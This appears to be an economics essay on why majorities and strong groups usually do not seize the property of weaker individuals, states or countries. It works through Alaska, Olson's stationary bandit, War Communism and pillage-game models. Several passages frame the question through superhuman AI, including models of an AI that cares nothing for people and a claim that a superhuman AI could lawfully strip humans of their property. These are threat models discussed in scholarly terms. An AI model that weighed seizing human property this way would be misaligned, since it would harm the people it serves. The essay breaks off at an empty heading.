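# Why larger groups usually do not seize what individuals, towns and small countries own

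## Being able to seize and choosing not to

To expropriate someone is to take their property without their consent, by force or by law. A large group could expropriate almost any person, town or small country within its reach, but seldom does. A billionaire whom most of his fellow citizens dislike keeps his fortune, although they outnumber him by hundreds of millions and elect the legislature that writes the tax code. Alaska, with about 740,000 people, keeps its houses, fishing boats and oil revenue, although the other 49 states have nearly all the votes in Congress and nearly all the soldiers. Liechtenstein, which has some 40,000 people and lies between Switzerland and Austria, has no army, yet neither neighbour has invaded to take the money in its banks.

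Economists, political scientists and philosophers explain why larger groups hold back largely by the drawbacks of seizure for the people who carry it out. Victims fight back or stop working, and bystanders start to worry about their own property. Large groups are also slow to organise, laws stand in the way, and many people think that stealing is wrong. Even so, larger groups have gone ahead in plenty of cases.

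### What counts as restraint

Expropriation is total when the takers leave the owner nothing and pay nothing. It is partial when they take only a share, or when they pay for what they take, as a city does when it buys a house over the owner's objections to widen a road. Even conquerors seldom expropriate totally. In *The case for AI property rights*, the essayist Guive Assadi names Tasmania as the closest case, where nineteenth-century settlers killed many of the inhabitants, removed the survivors to a penal colony and kept the island. But in India, some royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, until 1948.

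People disagree about where taxation ends and partial expropriation begins. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the US government take half of the stock of AI companies, calling it a one-time tax of 50 percent. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, replied that calling it a tax makes no difference. The contributor argued that taking half of a house is still taking, and that the Supreme Court once found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a patch of roof for a cable box. The argument depends heavily on who controls the asset. An income tax claims part of what an asset yields but leaves the owner in charge of it, whereas Sanders wanted the government in charge. By that test the Sanders plan counts as partial expropriation, unlike ordinary taxes.

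A sub-unit is a person, town, minority or small country that is much weaker than the rest of its group, such as a billionaire in his nation, Alaska in the United States, or Liechtenstein in Europe. A group shows restraint when it could seize a sub-unit's property, and the property is worth having, but it chooses not to. A group can show restraint and still regularly take part of what a sub-unit owns. For example, the federal government taxes Alaskans every year but has never tried to take everything they own.

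We can learn from a case only if the group has the power to take, the prize is worth the trouble, and the group declines. Many familiar examples don't meet all three conditions. Assadi's example of Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on the beach fails the second. Assadi offers it as evidence that organisations of very unequal sophistication respect each other's property, since the man is safe from a company with vastly more money, software and lawyers. But the cart and a day's takings would hardly cover the executives' time spent planning to take them, so Amazon gives up nothing by leaving him alone.

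Estonia fails as an example for a different reason. Russia has about a hundred times its population and has not invaded it since 1991, even though Estonia's ports, land and prosperous economy would be worth taking. But since 2004, an attack on Estonia has meant a war with NATO. Russia is weaker than Estonia and its allies once American, British and French forces are included, and it stays out because it is deterred. Alaska is an unusually clear example because it has no such protector against the other 49 states, which are the ones that would defend it against anyone else.

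It can be hard to check whether a group has declined to seize property. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace remarks that it is not hard to steal from minorities subtly, under the guise of justice. A majority that never passes a confiscation law may still fine, convict and refuse licences to the people it dislikes until much of their property has changed hands. Grace also warns against reading too much into cases where the group does hold back, since the reason may be unclear. Nobody plunders the left-handed, but that could be because of the law, because most people have no wish to plunder them, or because they would be ashamed to be seen doing it.

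The billionaire is a borderline case because the incentive to seize a fortune depends on how many people would share it. A $10 billion fortune divided among 340 million Americans comes to about $29 each, and few people would think that worth rewriting a constitution for. A president who could keep the money for himself and his friends would have a stronger incentive to seize it.

### The comparison a taker faces

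Grace begins with a single powerful creature and a single owner. At first glance, she writes, the creature will take the property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value of anything the owner might produce with it. For a selfish taker that last term needs trimming, because only the part of the owner's output that the taker could have bought cheaply or taxed is a loss to him. Her own objection goes further. The rule describes one taker and one victim, and real societies contain many of each, which brings in two costs that a solitary robber never meets. With those added, seizure pays only if

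prize > direct costs + lost production + precedent cost + coordination cost.

Direct costs are the soldiers, guards and clerks the seizure requires, plus whatever the fighting destroys. Lost production is what the victim would have gone on making that benefited the takers. Precedent cost is what the takers lose because other people now expect further seizures. Those people invest less, work less and hide more, and some of the takers may be victims of the next seizure. Coordination cost is the effort and risk of getting enough people to act together. Grace describes how this works where a majority has committed to enforcing the law. Anyone who tries to recruit a new majority for plunder risks punishment, as do people who listen and fail to report him, and the more people he recruits, the more likely someone is to report him.

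The same loss can easily be counted twice, under both lost production and precedent cost. If an Alaskan fisherman gives up fishing after the state takes his boat, the loss belongs under lost production. If a fisherman in Maine puts off buying a new boat because of what happened in Alaska, it belongs under precedent cost. Law is not a separate term because it works by raising the others, adding punishment to the direct costs and making conspirators harder to recruit. The sum leaves out conscience, which may lead someone who believes theft is wrong to turn down a very profitable seizure.

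When a seizure would cost at least about as much as it would gain, the owner's safety depends on how far the costs exceed the gains. Suppose the land is worth $100 and seizing it would cost $105. If the land rises in price by 6 percent, or someone invents a cheaper way to police it, the seizure pays and restraint ends. If seizing it would cost $300, the land's value has to triple first. The owner cannot easily tell which position he is in, because nobody seizes the land in either case. One would expect fifty years without a seizure if the costs were far higher than the gains, but also if they were only slightly higher and neither had changed much.

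Much of the recent interest in this comparison comes from people who expect AI systems to become more powerful than humans. In *Prefer law to values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson likened humans in such a future to retirees in a foreign country, who have no skills left to sell and need neighbours who respect their property. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had attacked. They would give AIs the right to own property and make contracts. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that cares nothing for people and concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot flee to a rival,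 and the AI gives no weight to the future. But the model assumes that humans keep producing something the AI wants. Other writers think the comparison fails when the gap in ability is wide enough. According to *On owning galaxies*, a vastly superhuman AI could obey property law fully and still find a way to get people to sign over everything they own.

### Alaska in numbers

Assadi's main example does not involve AI. He estimates the total wealth of Alaska, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion, and asks why the rest of America does not take it. Expropriation is illegal, he says, but the other 49 states could amend the constitution to allow it (ratification takes only 38). They would also easily win a civil war. Assadi accepts that Americans' concern for Alaskans is part of the explanation. In his view, the biggest reason is that total expropriation would destroy trust in property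 everywhere and lead to economic catastrophe.

The trillion dollars is a rough, high estimate. It comes to about $1.35 million for every Alaskan, more than twice the average private wealth of an American, so it makes sense only if it includes the state's own land, oil and investment fund. The figure for US output is more reliable. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2026) reported that a $190.7 billion deficit with the rest of the world in the last quarter of 2025 equalled 2.4 percent of gross domestic product. This implies that the country was producing about $32 trillion a year, give or take half a trillion for rounding. The US population is about 340 million.

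Shared equally, $1 trillion would be a one-time payment of roughly $2,900 a person. That is 3.1 percent of a year's output, or what the United States produces in about eleven days. If seeing Alaska stripped of its wealth lowered national output by 3.1 percent for one year, the loss would cancel the gain. By comparison, output fell by about 4 percent in the recession of 2007–09.

A lasting loss can be far smaller and still cancel the gain. At an assumed interest rate of 5 percent, $1 trillion yields $50 billion a year, or 0.16 percent of output, so a permanent fall in output of that size would be enough. The $1 trillion figure is the weakest number in the calculation, so it is worth testing other values.

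| Value of the prize | Share per person | One-year loss of output that cancels it | Permanent loss that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $1,500 | 1.6% | 0.08% |
| $1 trillion | $2,900 | 3.1% | 0.16% |
| $2 trillion | $5,900 | 6.3% | 0.31% |

Each of these percentages is the size of loss that would make the seizure pointless, not an estimate of the loss that would follow. Alaska produces well under 1 percent of national output, so even a full year of idleness there would not reach 3.1 percent. Most of a one-year loss that large would have to come from people in the other 49 states who lost confidence in their own titles.

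Assadi's evidence that they would is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he said industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Those falls are much larger than anything in the table, but they are a poor guide to the Alaskan case. Russia was coming out of a world war and fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took from nearly everyone who owned anything. Alaskans are only about one in 460 Americans, so a homeowner in Ohio might decide that the seizures would stop with Alaska and keep paying her mortgage.

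A better reason to think the seizure would yield less than it seems is that most of Alaska's wealth is land, pipelines, houses and drilling rights, not cash. Somebody would have to buy these before anyone in Ohio could receive her $2,900. The trillion-dollar valuation is based on what people pay when ownership is secure. Buyers would offer less for titles that existed only because the government had just cancelled the previous ones, since it could cancel theirs too.

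Seizing what Alaskans own would also involve some direct difficulties. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, pointed out that Alaskans own a lot of guns and would put up some fight, and added that he felt he was more or less in an Alaskan's position. Assadi also says little about coordination. The states could change the law, but a campaign to get two-thirds of Congress and 38 legislatures to rob one state would take years, in public, with every other small state watching. Alaska may be safe for several reasons, each of which would be enough on its own. If so, its safety is weak evidence for any one explanation, including the one Assadi prefers.

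The calculation so far also assumes that the gains are spread as widely as the losses. Suppose instead that a faction of 1 percent of Americans, 3.4 million people, took Alaska and kept it. Each of them would gain about $294,000. If national output then fell by 3.1 percent for a year and all Americans shared the loss equally, each member of the faction would lose about $2,900.

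## When a single seizure pays for itself

Suppose a taker has soldiers of his own and faces a single victim whom nobody else is watching. He needs no allies and frightens no other owners, so only direct costs and lost production can make the seizure unprofitable.

### What the taker pays

An owner who fights back kills some of the taker's men and wrecks some of what they came for. Even an owner who cannot win can burn the barn or slaughter the cattle. If the property survives, the taker has to find people to run it. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) reports that when the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry, the former owners and their agents fled. The new government had to build a bureaucracy of chief committees, one for each main class of goods, to tell the factories what to deliver and what supplies they would get.

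Owners who see a seizure coming also move what they can. The economist Mancur Olson notes that capital often leaves dictatorships for stable democracies, even though it is scarce in the dictatorships and earns only modest returns in the democracies. The taker may also have overestimated how much there was to seize. When the Bolsheviks took over the banks, they believed the banks held a great deal of private wealth that the state could spend at once, but Harrison and Markevich find that the takeover did little to relieve the shortage of revenue or foreign currency.

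These costs all come around the time of the seizure, but the loss of the victim's later output continues for years. Olson built a theory of government on that loss.

### The bandit who stays

Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) draws the idea from the career of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed the people in his territory heavily, but he also used his army to suppress bandits and defeated the large band led by the roving bandit White Wolf. Most people there apparently much preferred Feng to the bandits. This puzzled Olson at first, since the bandits robbed them and left, while Feng robbed them continuously.

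A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because the next gang will get whatever he leaves. People who expect this produce little that can be stolen, so the bandit finds little. If he can hold a territory and keep other thieves out, he can become a stationary bandit, who takes a steady share each year and lets his subjects keep the rest. They then have a reason to work and save, and he gets more than he could by plunder. He also gains by forbidding murder, which leaves him fewer people to tax, and by paying for some public works. If he takes a third of all income, he gets a third of whatever a new road adds to it, so he keeps building until the last dollar he spends raises his subjects' income by only three dollars.

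How large a share should he take? Suppose that his subjects would produce 100 a year if he took nothing, and that they produce 100(1 − t) when he takes a share t. His yearly take is then

100t(1 − t),

which is zero when he takes nothing and zero again when he tries to take everything. It peaks at 25, when t is one half. Raising the share from 50 to 51 percent would bring him another 0.5 from an output of 50. But output would fall by 1, and half of that would have been his, so he gains nothing. His subjects keep 25, and nobody produces the other 50.

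Takers who also earn income in the economy they take from take less. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a self-interested majority redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would take, because its members also have market incomes that heavy taxes would shrink. Suppose the rulers in the example earn a third of all market income. Their best tax is one quarter, which brings them 18.75 in revenue and leaves them 18.75 of their own earnings. If they earn half or more, they do best by taking nothing. McGuire and Olson call a group with a stake that large a "super-encompassing" interest.

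A small group has the opposite incentive. Olson estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity. Such a lobby gains from further transfers until society loses at least a hundred times what the lobby wins. So a faction of 1 percent could profit from seizing Alaska even if the country lost by it.

### Patient and impatient takers

The stationary bandit can still change his mind and take everything. Suppose that by seizing his subjects' animals, tools and stores he would clear 200, and that he would never get anything from them again. If he taxes them, he gets 25 now and 25 every year after that. Which is better depends on his discount factor, written δ, which is what a payment of 1 due in a year is worth to him today. The taxes are worth

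25 + 25δ + 25δ² + … = 25/(1 − δ).

This equals 200 when δ is 0.875. A more patient taker does better by taxing, and a less patient one by seizing.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing 25 a year | Compared with seizing 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | Taxing pays more |
| 0.90 | 250 | Taxing pays more |
| 0.875 | 200 | Equal |
| 0.80 | 125 | Seizing pays more |
| 0.50 | 50 | Seizing pays more |

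A discount factor of 0.875 is the same as an interest rate of about 14 percent. A ruler can discount future taxes this heavily without being very impatient, because he might lose power before he can collect them. If he would discount safe income at only 5 percent a year, and has about an 8 percent chance of losing power each year, his discount factor is 0.875.

Resistance makes a ruler more willing to wait. If the owners burn or hide 75 of the 200, he gets 125, and seizing pays only if his discount factor is below 0.8. Seizing becomes more attractive if the victims recover. If they went back to work after the seizure and paid him 12.5 a year from the following year on, seizing would pay at any discount factor below about 0.93, so even a fairly patient ruler would rob them.

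Olson considered the extreme case of an autocrat who thinks only about the coming year. Such a ruler gains by confiscating any asset he can easily take that is worth more than a year's tax on it, and by repudiating his debts and printing money. His subjects know that he or his successor may come to think this way, and that no judge can make him keep a promise not to act on it. They therefore invest less, even under a patient king. Olson thought this gave people good reason to sincerely wish their king a long life, and to favour hereditary succession, although a king's son is hardly ever the best person for the job. He also claimed that no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers has ever respected its subjects' property.

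### Keeping little worth stealing

A roving bandit is not restrained by the wish to tax his victims next year. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) describes how villagers in west central Africa found another way to make plunder unattractive. In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans travelled inland from the Angolan coast to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people, and the traders controlled the supply of guns to the interior. Most villages had no defences, so a caravan could rob one and return to the coast with little fear of being caught. The villagers could refuse to trade with it again, but that would not stop it from robbing them a second time.

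In Leeson's model, a village first decides how much to produce. If it builds up a large stock of goods, a caravan of traders gains more by plundering it than by trading with it. The village can avoid plunder by keeping barely enough to live on, because then neither plunder nor trade will cover the cost of the journey and the traders stay at home.

Villagers could keep traders from robbing them by trading on credit. They left the rubber and ivory in the forest until a trader had paid for them, usually in goods they soon used up, such as cloth, alcohol and tobacco. The trader then had nothing to steal and had to come back later for what he had bought. A trader will lend this way if his discount factor is higher than his profit from staying at home divided by his profit from the trade. For instance, if he makes 60 at home and 80 from the trade, his discount factor must be above 0.75.

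The villagers would repay the trader because they expected him to return and take whatever they had if they didn't. A trader called Hassani took ten men and ten goats from a chief who could not repay him. In Leeson's model this threat is always enough, but only because the model leaves out the months of hunting that a village avoids by defaulting. A village with very few goats might well have preferred to default.

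Leeson also argues that a loan gave the trader a stake in the villagers' safety, because a debtor who was killed could not collect rubber to repay it. Lenders therefore had a motive to punish other caravans that raided their debtors. His evidence for this is thin. In his example, chiefs and traders from Bihe had three caravans plundered because they felt cheated in a business deal, not to avenge a village.

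Leeson's main evidence comes from the writings of about twenty European travellers. They seldom mention credit of this kind in the first half of the century, when slaves made up more of the trade and a village could not leave its wealth in the forest. They mention it often after the abolition of the Angolan slave trade in 1836 and of slavery in 1858, as ivory, rubber and wax became more important. The timing fits his explanation, but it also fits the more ordinary one that hunters wanted to be sure of their pay before spending months in the forest. The traveller Paul Pogge reported that people would gather little unless a trader paid them first, and that the trader might then wait years for the goods.

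Villages whose wealth was mostly slaves and livestock remained exposed to robbery. Many demanded tribute from visiting traders before doing business with them. Leeson compares the tribute to an insurance premium, because peaceful traders paid it and it helped make up for what others stole. An impatient caravan could still refuse to pay and rob the village.

### Victims who destroy the prize

An owner with something worth taking may destroy it out of anger, even when he would be better off keeping what the taker leaves him. Bosman and van Winden tested this in the laboratory in *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-take Experiment* (2002). Their earlier version of the study, *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game* (2000), lists the result for every pair of players.

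The 78 subjects, nearly all of them students in Amsterdam, first worked at a computer task for half an hour and earned up to 15 guilders, or about $7.50. The experimenters then paired them at random. One member of each pair, the taker, announced what share of the other's earnings he would take. The victim could then destroy any part of those earnings before the transfer, but could not touch the taker's money. Each subject played only once, so a victim could not hope to teach the taker to behave better next time.

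On average the takers claimed 58.5 percent of their victims' earnings, and the most common claim was 70 percent. Eight of the 39 victims (21 percent) destroyed income, and seven of them destroyed all or nearly all of it. A victim who cared only about money would have destroyed nothing, since keeping 30 percent of his earnings is better than keeping none. Those who destroyed income reported much more irritation and contempt than the others. Several who held back said they were very tempted but needed the money.

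The individual results can be grouped by the size of the claim to find out when greed stopped paying.

| Share claimed | Pairs | Victims who destroyed income | Average share the taker received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | 13 | 0 | 30% |
| 60–67% | 7 | 0 | 65% |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 55% |
| 75–100% | 8 | 5 | 31% |

The takers who claimed about two thirds did best, and those who claimed more than 70 percent did hardly better than those who claimed half or less. Each group had so few pairs, though, that a handful of different students could have changed which claims did best. Many takers said they wanted as much money as possible and kept their claims down only because they expected the victims to retaliate.

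It is hard to know how far this applies to farms and houses. Giving up a few guilders is a cheap way to express contempt, but a farmer who burns his grain may starve. On the other hand, he may also be much angrier than a student who has lost half an hour's pay.

### Russia under War Communism

Producers can also hurt a taker by producing less the following year. War Communism, Assadi's example, is the largest case. The government began requisitioning grain in the early summer of 1918 and set compulsory quotas for each region in 1919. It treated everything beyond seed and the peasants' own food as surplus, and paid far less for it than it was worth. In terms of the earlier example, t was close to 1 for this surplus. The peasants sowed less, and when officials found less grain than they expected, they accused richer peasants of hoarding it and later made whole villages responsible for the quota.

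Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, reconstructed the country's national income for these years. Output per head fell by a fifth between 1913 and 1917, then halved in the next two years. Industrial production eventually settled about three quarters below its prewar level, close to the 80 percent fall that Assadi quotes.

Markevich and Harrison partly use timing to separate the damage done by seizure from the damage done by the civil war. The fiercest battles between the Red and White armies came in 1919, but output fell fastest before then, and half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918. The losses were also concentrated in the sectors that the government nationalised. They take this as strong evidence that confiscation and rule by decree caused more disruption than the fighting.

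Harrison and Markevich report that between 1917 and 1919, peasant sowings fell by a fifth in provinces that saw fighting and by 12 percent in provinces that saw none. If sowings would have fallen equally in both groups without battles, the fighting caused about 8 percentage points of the 20-point fall, and other causes account for the remaining 12.

Seizure was probably not responsible for all 12. The historian Lars Lih points out that peasants already had little reason to grow grain for sale, because the towns had nothing to sell them in return. The industrial sectors that collapsed were largely those that had expanded to supply the tsar's army, and Russia made peace with Germany in March 1918, so some of their output might have disappeared under any government. The records for 1918 are also the worst of the whole period. Seizure very likely did great harm, but nobody can say very precisely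 how much.

Russian output fell by more than half, far more than in the average civil war since 1945. Spanish output fell by a little over a quarter between 1935 and 1938. The Confederate states lost about half of their production in the American Civil War, but unlike the Bolsheviks, they lost the war.

In 1921, after two very poor harvests, bad weather struck the main grain regions of the centre and east. More than five million people may have died of hunger and disease. Harrison and Markevich blame the weather, the years of fighting and Bolshevik policy, and think their effects are hard to separate.

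The Bolsheviks continued a policy that was shrinking their own food supply because they had hungry cities and an army to feed, almost no tax revenue, and no credit. They also had good reason to doubt that they would still be in power after the next harvest. Olson would expect a ruler with such a short horizon to behave this way. In March 1921, with the opposing armies largely beaten, the Bolsheviks announced the New Economic Policy, which brought back private trade between the villages and the towns. The economy began to recover the following year.

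Stalin is much harder to explain in this way. By 1929 he had no serious rival and would rule for another 24 years, yet his government stripped the countryside of grain again. Markevich and Harrison report that productivity fell in both farming and industry, so total output did not grow at first. The famine of the early 1930s caused between 5.5 and 6.5 million premature deaths. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the general objection that Olson's bandit is a kind of profit-maximiser, whereas Stalin and Mao were not.

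Olson could answer, as he wrote, that most of the cost of autocrats comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, and that the Soviet dictators' preferences took up a large part of the country's output. This explains why Stalin wanted so much, but it also weakens the case for restraint. A ruler who wants steel mills and tanks may accept a smaller economy if he controls more of it, so his subjects are not much safer if he expects to rule for a long time.

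### Who is left unprotected

Even a patient ruler who wants only revenue takes a great deal. Olson gives the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the Roman emperors as examples of rulers who collected as much as they could. In the worked example, the subjects keep 25 of the 100 they could have produced, and the ruler has no reason to leave them more.

The ruler's restraint also depends on how productive his subjects are. His yearly take in the example is a quarter of their potential output, meaning what they would produce untaxed. At a discount factor of 0.95, taxing them is therefore worth five times their potential output. If that output is 100, taxing them is worth 500, and he prefers it to a seizure worth 200. If it falls below 40 while their property is still worth 200 to him, he does better by seizing the property, even though he is as patient as before. An owner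 who has stopped working altogether is protected only by the direct costs of robbing him. Thompson's model of AI has the same limit.

Hard-working owners can be in the same position if someone else could do their work. A ruler who can bring in settlers who will farm the land as well and pay him as much loses no future revenue by evicting the people who live there. A conqueror who wants a country's land is therefore more dangerous to its inhabitants than one who wants their taxes.

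Olson argues that hunting-and-gathering tribes had little reason to enslave each other, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. But that gave them no reason to leave each other's hunting grounds alone. The settlers in Tasmania also had little use for anything its inhabitants produced, but they wanted the island.

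## The fear of being next

An owner who produces nothing that others want may still be safe if robbing him would make the robbers' own property less secure. Assadi thinks this protects people who live entirely off what they own. If their fellow citizens seized their property, everyone would learn that a large enough group can take what a smaller one owns, and nearly everyone belongs to some smaller group.

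The argument has four premises:

1. A seizure succeeds, and other people hear of it.
2. They come to expect further seizures.
3. Each person who took part might be a victim of a later one.
4. For most of them, that added risk outweighs what they gained.

If all four hold, each taker would prefer that nobody start, but may still take part if others do. Suppose a voter in Ohio knows that the other states will seize Alaska however she votes. Her own house will be equally at risk whether or not she accepts her share of the proceeds, so she may as well accept it. The fear restrains her only if her refusal might stop the seizure. It should therefore restrain the members of a five-person junta more than it restrains millions of voters.

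### How much fear cancels the gain

Let W be what a taker owns and g what she gains, so that she has W + g after the seizure. If the seizure raises her chance of later losing everything by p, she loses p(W + g) on average. This equals her gain when

p = g/(W + g).

The Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026) estimates that US households and nonprofit organisations had a net worth of $195.9 trillion at the end of June 2026. The Census Bureau's latest population estimate, reported in the National Association of Home Builders' *U.S. Population Growth Slows in 2025* (2026), is 341.8 million, so average wealth is about $573,000 a person. If each American would get $2,900 from Alaska, the break-even risk is 0.5 percent, or one in 200. *Households; Net Worth, Level* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's data service FRED, excludes nonprofits and gives $175.3 trillion for the end of 2025. Using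 that figure lowers average wealth to about $513,000 and raises the break-even risk to nearly 0.6 percent.

A risk of one in 200 spread over forty years is about one in 8,000 a year. It seems quite plausible that the open robbery of a whole state would raise people's risk by at least that much. But nobody could measure a change that small, so nobody could prove the increase to a voter who doubted it.

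The average also hides large differences between people.

| What the taker owns | Added risk of losing everything that cancels $2,900 |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 22% |
| $100,000 | 2.8% |
| $573,000 | 0.5% |
| $5 million | 0.06% |

Higher-income households own a disproportionate share of assets such as stocks, as the Federal Reserve notes, so most Americans have less than the average. Someone with $10,000 would gain on average from the seizure even if it gave her a one in five chance of losing all her money. Anyone seizing property later would also probably choose someone richer. The wealthy have the strongest reason to fear a precedent, but they are a minority of voters.

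The formula also leaves out what a taker might gain from later seizures. Suppose the states then take everything owned by the people of another state of Alaska's size, picked at random, where wealth is average. An American has about a one in 460 chance of living there, so her average loss is about $1,240. But the other states receive whatever the victims lose, so her average gain is also about $1,240, and someone who cared only about averages would have no reason to object.

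Later seizures cost the average American money when they destroy property as well as move it. If half of the value disappeared each time, the average loss would be about $620 per seizure, and about five seizures would cancel the original $2,900 gain. They are also bad for anyone who would suffer much more from losing her home than she would enjoy an extra $1,240, which is probably almost everyone.

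### Who can safely expel whom

Whether someone who joins in a seizure will be next depends on who is left afterward. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models a group in which no court or constitution enforces promises. Each member has a fixed amount of power. Any coalition with more than half of the group's power can expel the other members, who lose everything and cannot come back. The remaining members share the spoils in proportion to their power, but they can then expel one another under the same rule, and everyone can see this in advance.

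A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller self-enforcing group within it holds more than half of the coalition's power. Because this definition refers to itself, one applies it starting from the smallest case. One person alone is self-enforcing, because there is nobody to expel him. A pair with unequal power is not self-enforcing, because the stronger member can expel the weaker. One can then check groups of three, and so on.

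Suppose Ann has power 3, Bob has 4 and Carol has 5. Any two of them can expel the third. But if Bob and Carol expel Ann, Carol will then expel Bob, because she is stronger than him by 5 to 4. Bob foresees this, so he refuses to join her. Ann refuses to join either of the others for the same reason, and all three stay. If Carol has 8 instead of 5, she is stronger than Ann and Bob together, so she expels them both without help.

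If Carol gets her 5 back and Dan joins with 0.5, the total is 12.5, so a coalition needs more than 6.25 to expel the others. Seven coalitions have that much without including everyone.

| Coalition | Power | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob | 7 | Bob expels Ann |
| Ann, Carol | 8 | Carol expels Ann |
| Bob, Carol | 9 | Carol expels Bob |
| Ann, Bob, Dan | 7.5 | Bob expels both, 4 against 3.5 |
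| Ann, Carol, Dan | 8.5 | Carol expels both, 5 against 3.5 |
| Bob, Carol, Dan | 9.5 | Carol expels both, 5 against 4.5 |
| Ann, Bob, Carol | 12 | Nothing |

Only Ann, Bob and Carol can act together without one of them losing everything in the next round, so they expel Dan. Expelling him is safe for all three because it restores the standoff that protected them before he arrived.

Dan is vulnerable because he is too weak to affect that standoff. If his power were 1.5, the group would expel Carol instead. Ann and Dan together would outweigh Bob by 4.5 to 4, so the three of them could expel Carol without Bob then expelling the other two. Ann, Bob and Carol could still expel Dan safely, but members prefer the self-enforcing coalition with the least total power because it gives each of them a larger share. Bob would get 47 percent of the spoils by expelling Carol and only 33 percent by expelling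 Dan.

Weak members can also protect each other. Suppose Dan has 0.5 and a fifth member, Eve, has 0.6. If only one of them were a member, Ann, Bob and Carol would expel that person. Together, though, Dan and Eve have 1.1, more than Bob's lead over Ann, so Ann, Bob, Dan and Eve can expel Carol and then stay together.

In this model, fear of being next protects people whose removal would upset the balance of power among the rest, but not necessarily anyone else. Alaska has so few people that the other 49 states could expel it without much changing which coalitions of states have a majority. Liechtenstein matters even less to the balance of power in Europe.

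Dan might still be safe because he has so little to take. Expelling him raises Carol's share from 40 percent to 41.7 percent, and she might not bother if it took any effort. But Dan has little only because the model ties each member's share to his power. A weak member with a large fortune, like Liechtenstein, would be much more tempting.

The standoff between Ann, Bob and Carol also depends on distrust. If Carol could make a binding promise never to expel Bob, the two of them could safely rob Ann. Courts and treaties that make promises reliable may therefore help takers as well as owners.

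### When the winners grow stronger

Ann, Bob and Carol have the same power after an expulsion as before it, but real takers often grow stronger, because money buys soldiers and lawyers. The economist James Jordan allowed for this in *Pillage and property* (2006). In his model, any group can rob any less powerful group at no cost and with no risk of failure, and the robbery destroys no property and doesn't reduce production. Any restraint must therefore come from the balance of power among the owners.

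Jordan describes that balance with a power function, which gives each group a number that depends on who belongs to it and what they own. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, list three conditions it must meet. A group never loses power by gaining a member. It never loses power when members become richer, and if all of them do, it becomes strictly more powerful. When someone proposes a robbery, those who would gain fight those who would lose, and everyone else stays out.

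In the simplest version, a group's power is its total wealth. Suppose three owners have 100 between them.

| What the three own | What happens |
|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | Nobody can rob the rich owner |
| 50, 50, 0 | Neither rich owner can rob the other |
| 50, 25, 25 | The two poorer owners can hold off the rich one if they stand together |
| 33⅓ each | Two rob the third and have 50 each |
| 51, 24.5, 24.5 | The rich owner takes everything |
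| 49, 25.5, 25.5 | The two poorer owners take everything and have 50 each |
| 50, 26, 24 | The owner with 26 robs the owner with 24 |

The distribution of 50, 25 and 25 lasts only if the poorer owners fear being next. If one of them stood by, the rich owner could easily rob the other. He would then have 75 and could take the remaining 25 as well. A poorer owner who foresees this defends his neighbour. Together they have 50, which is just enough to stop the rich owner, who also has 50.

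The first three distributions in the table, in any order, form what Jordan calls a stable set. No single robbery leads from one distribution in the set to another, and a single robbery can turn any distribution outside the set into one inside it. These two properties alone do not rule out every robbery, since the rich owner could still move from 50, 25 and 25 to 75, 25 and 0. But that distribution is outside the set, and the next robbery leaves him with everything. Rowat and Kerber report Jordan's proof that stable sets are the ones that survive when owners look ahead and have consistent expectations about what would follow each robbery.

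The table also shows that a small shift in wealth can upset this balance. If one percent of the wealth moves to the rich owner, he takes everything, and if one percent moves away from him, he loses everything. Jordan proved that every stable set contains only finitely many distributions, although there are infinitely many ways to divide 100. Some power functions have no stable set, such as one that multiplies the number of members, raised to some power, by their total wealth, raised to another. In a later paper, *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), he concluded that the balance is typically too delicate to support every efficient distribution, and proposed a broader idea of stability that can.

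Property in most countries survives large shifts in wealth. When house prices rise by 10 percent in one town and fall in another, the richer town does not plunder the poorer one. One reason is that robbery uses up resources and reduces production. If attackers needed 10 percent more power than defenders, an owner with 51 units of power could not beat two others who had 49 between them. The losses from an attack give owners some protection that the fear of being next does not provide by itself.

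The outcome changes again when the number of people on each side matters more than their wealth. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia, 2015) studies robberies that succeed when the people who gain outnumber the people who lose. If the two sides are equal in number, the richer side wins. With three owners, the stable distributions are those in which two have 50 each and the third has nothing.

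Either of the two rich owners could try to recruit the poor one to rob the other. But to gain anything, he would have to end up with more than 50. His victim and his recruit would then each have less than 50, and could join to take everything from him and have 50 each. The fear of a further robbery keeps the two rich owners from attacking each other, but it doesn't protect the third, since they have already taken everything from him. With larger odd numbers of owners, the stable outcome that treats everyone alike in advance is also one where a bare majority shares all the wealth equally and the rest own nothing.

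Owners with equal wealth would be safer if allies added no strength. Suppose a group is only as powerful as its richest member, as when two sides settle a dispute by single combat. Three owners who each hold a third of the wealth are then secure, because any two of them together are no stronger than the third. They would be just as safe if nobody looked ahead.

### Dividing lines

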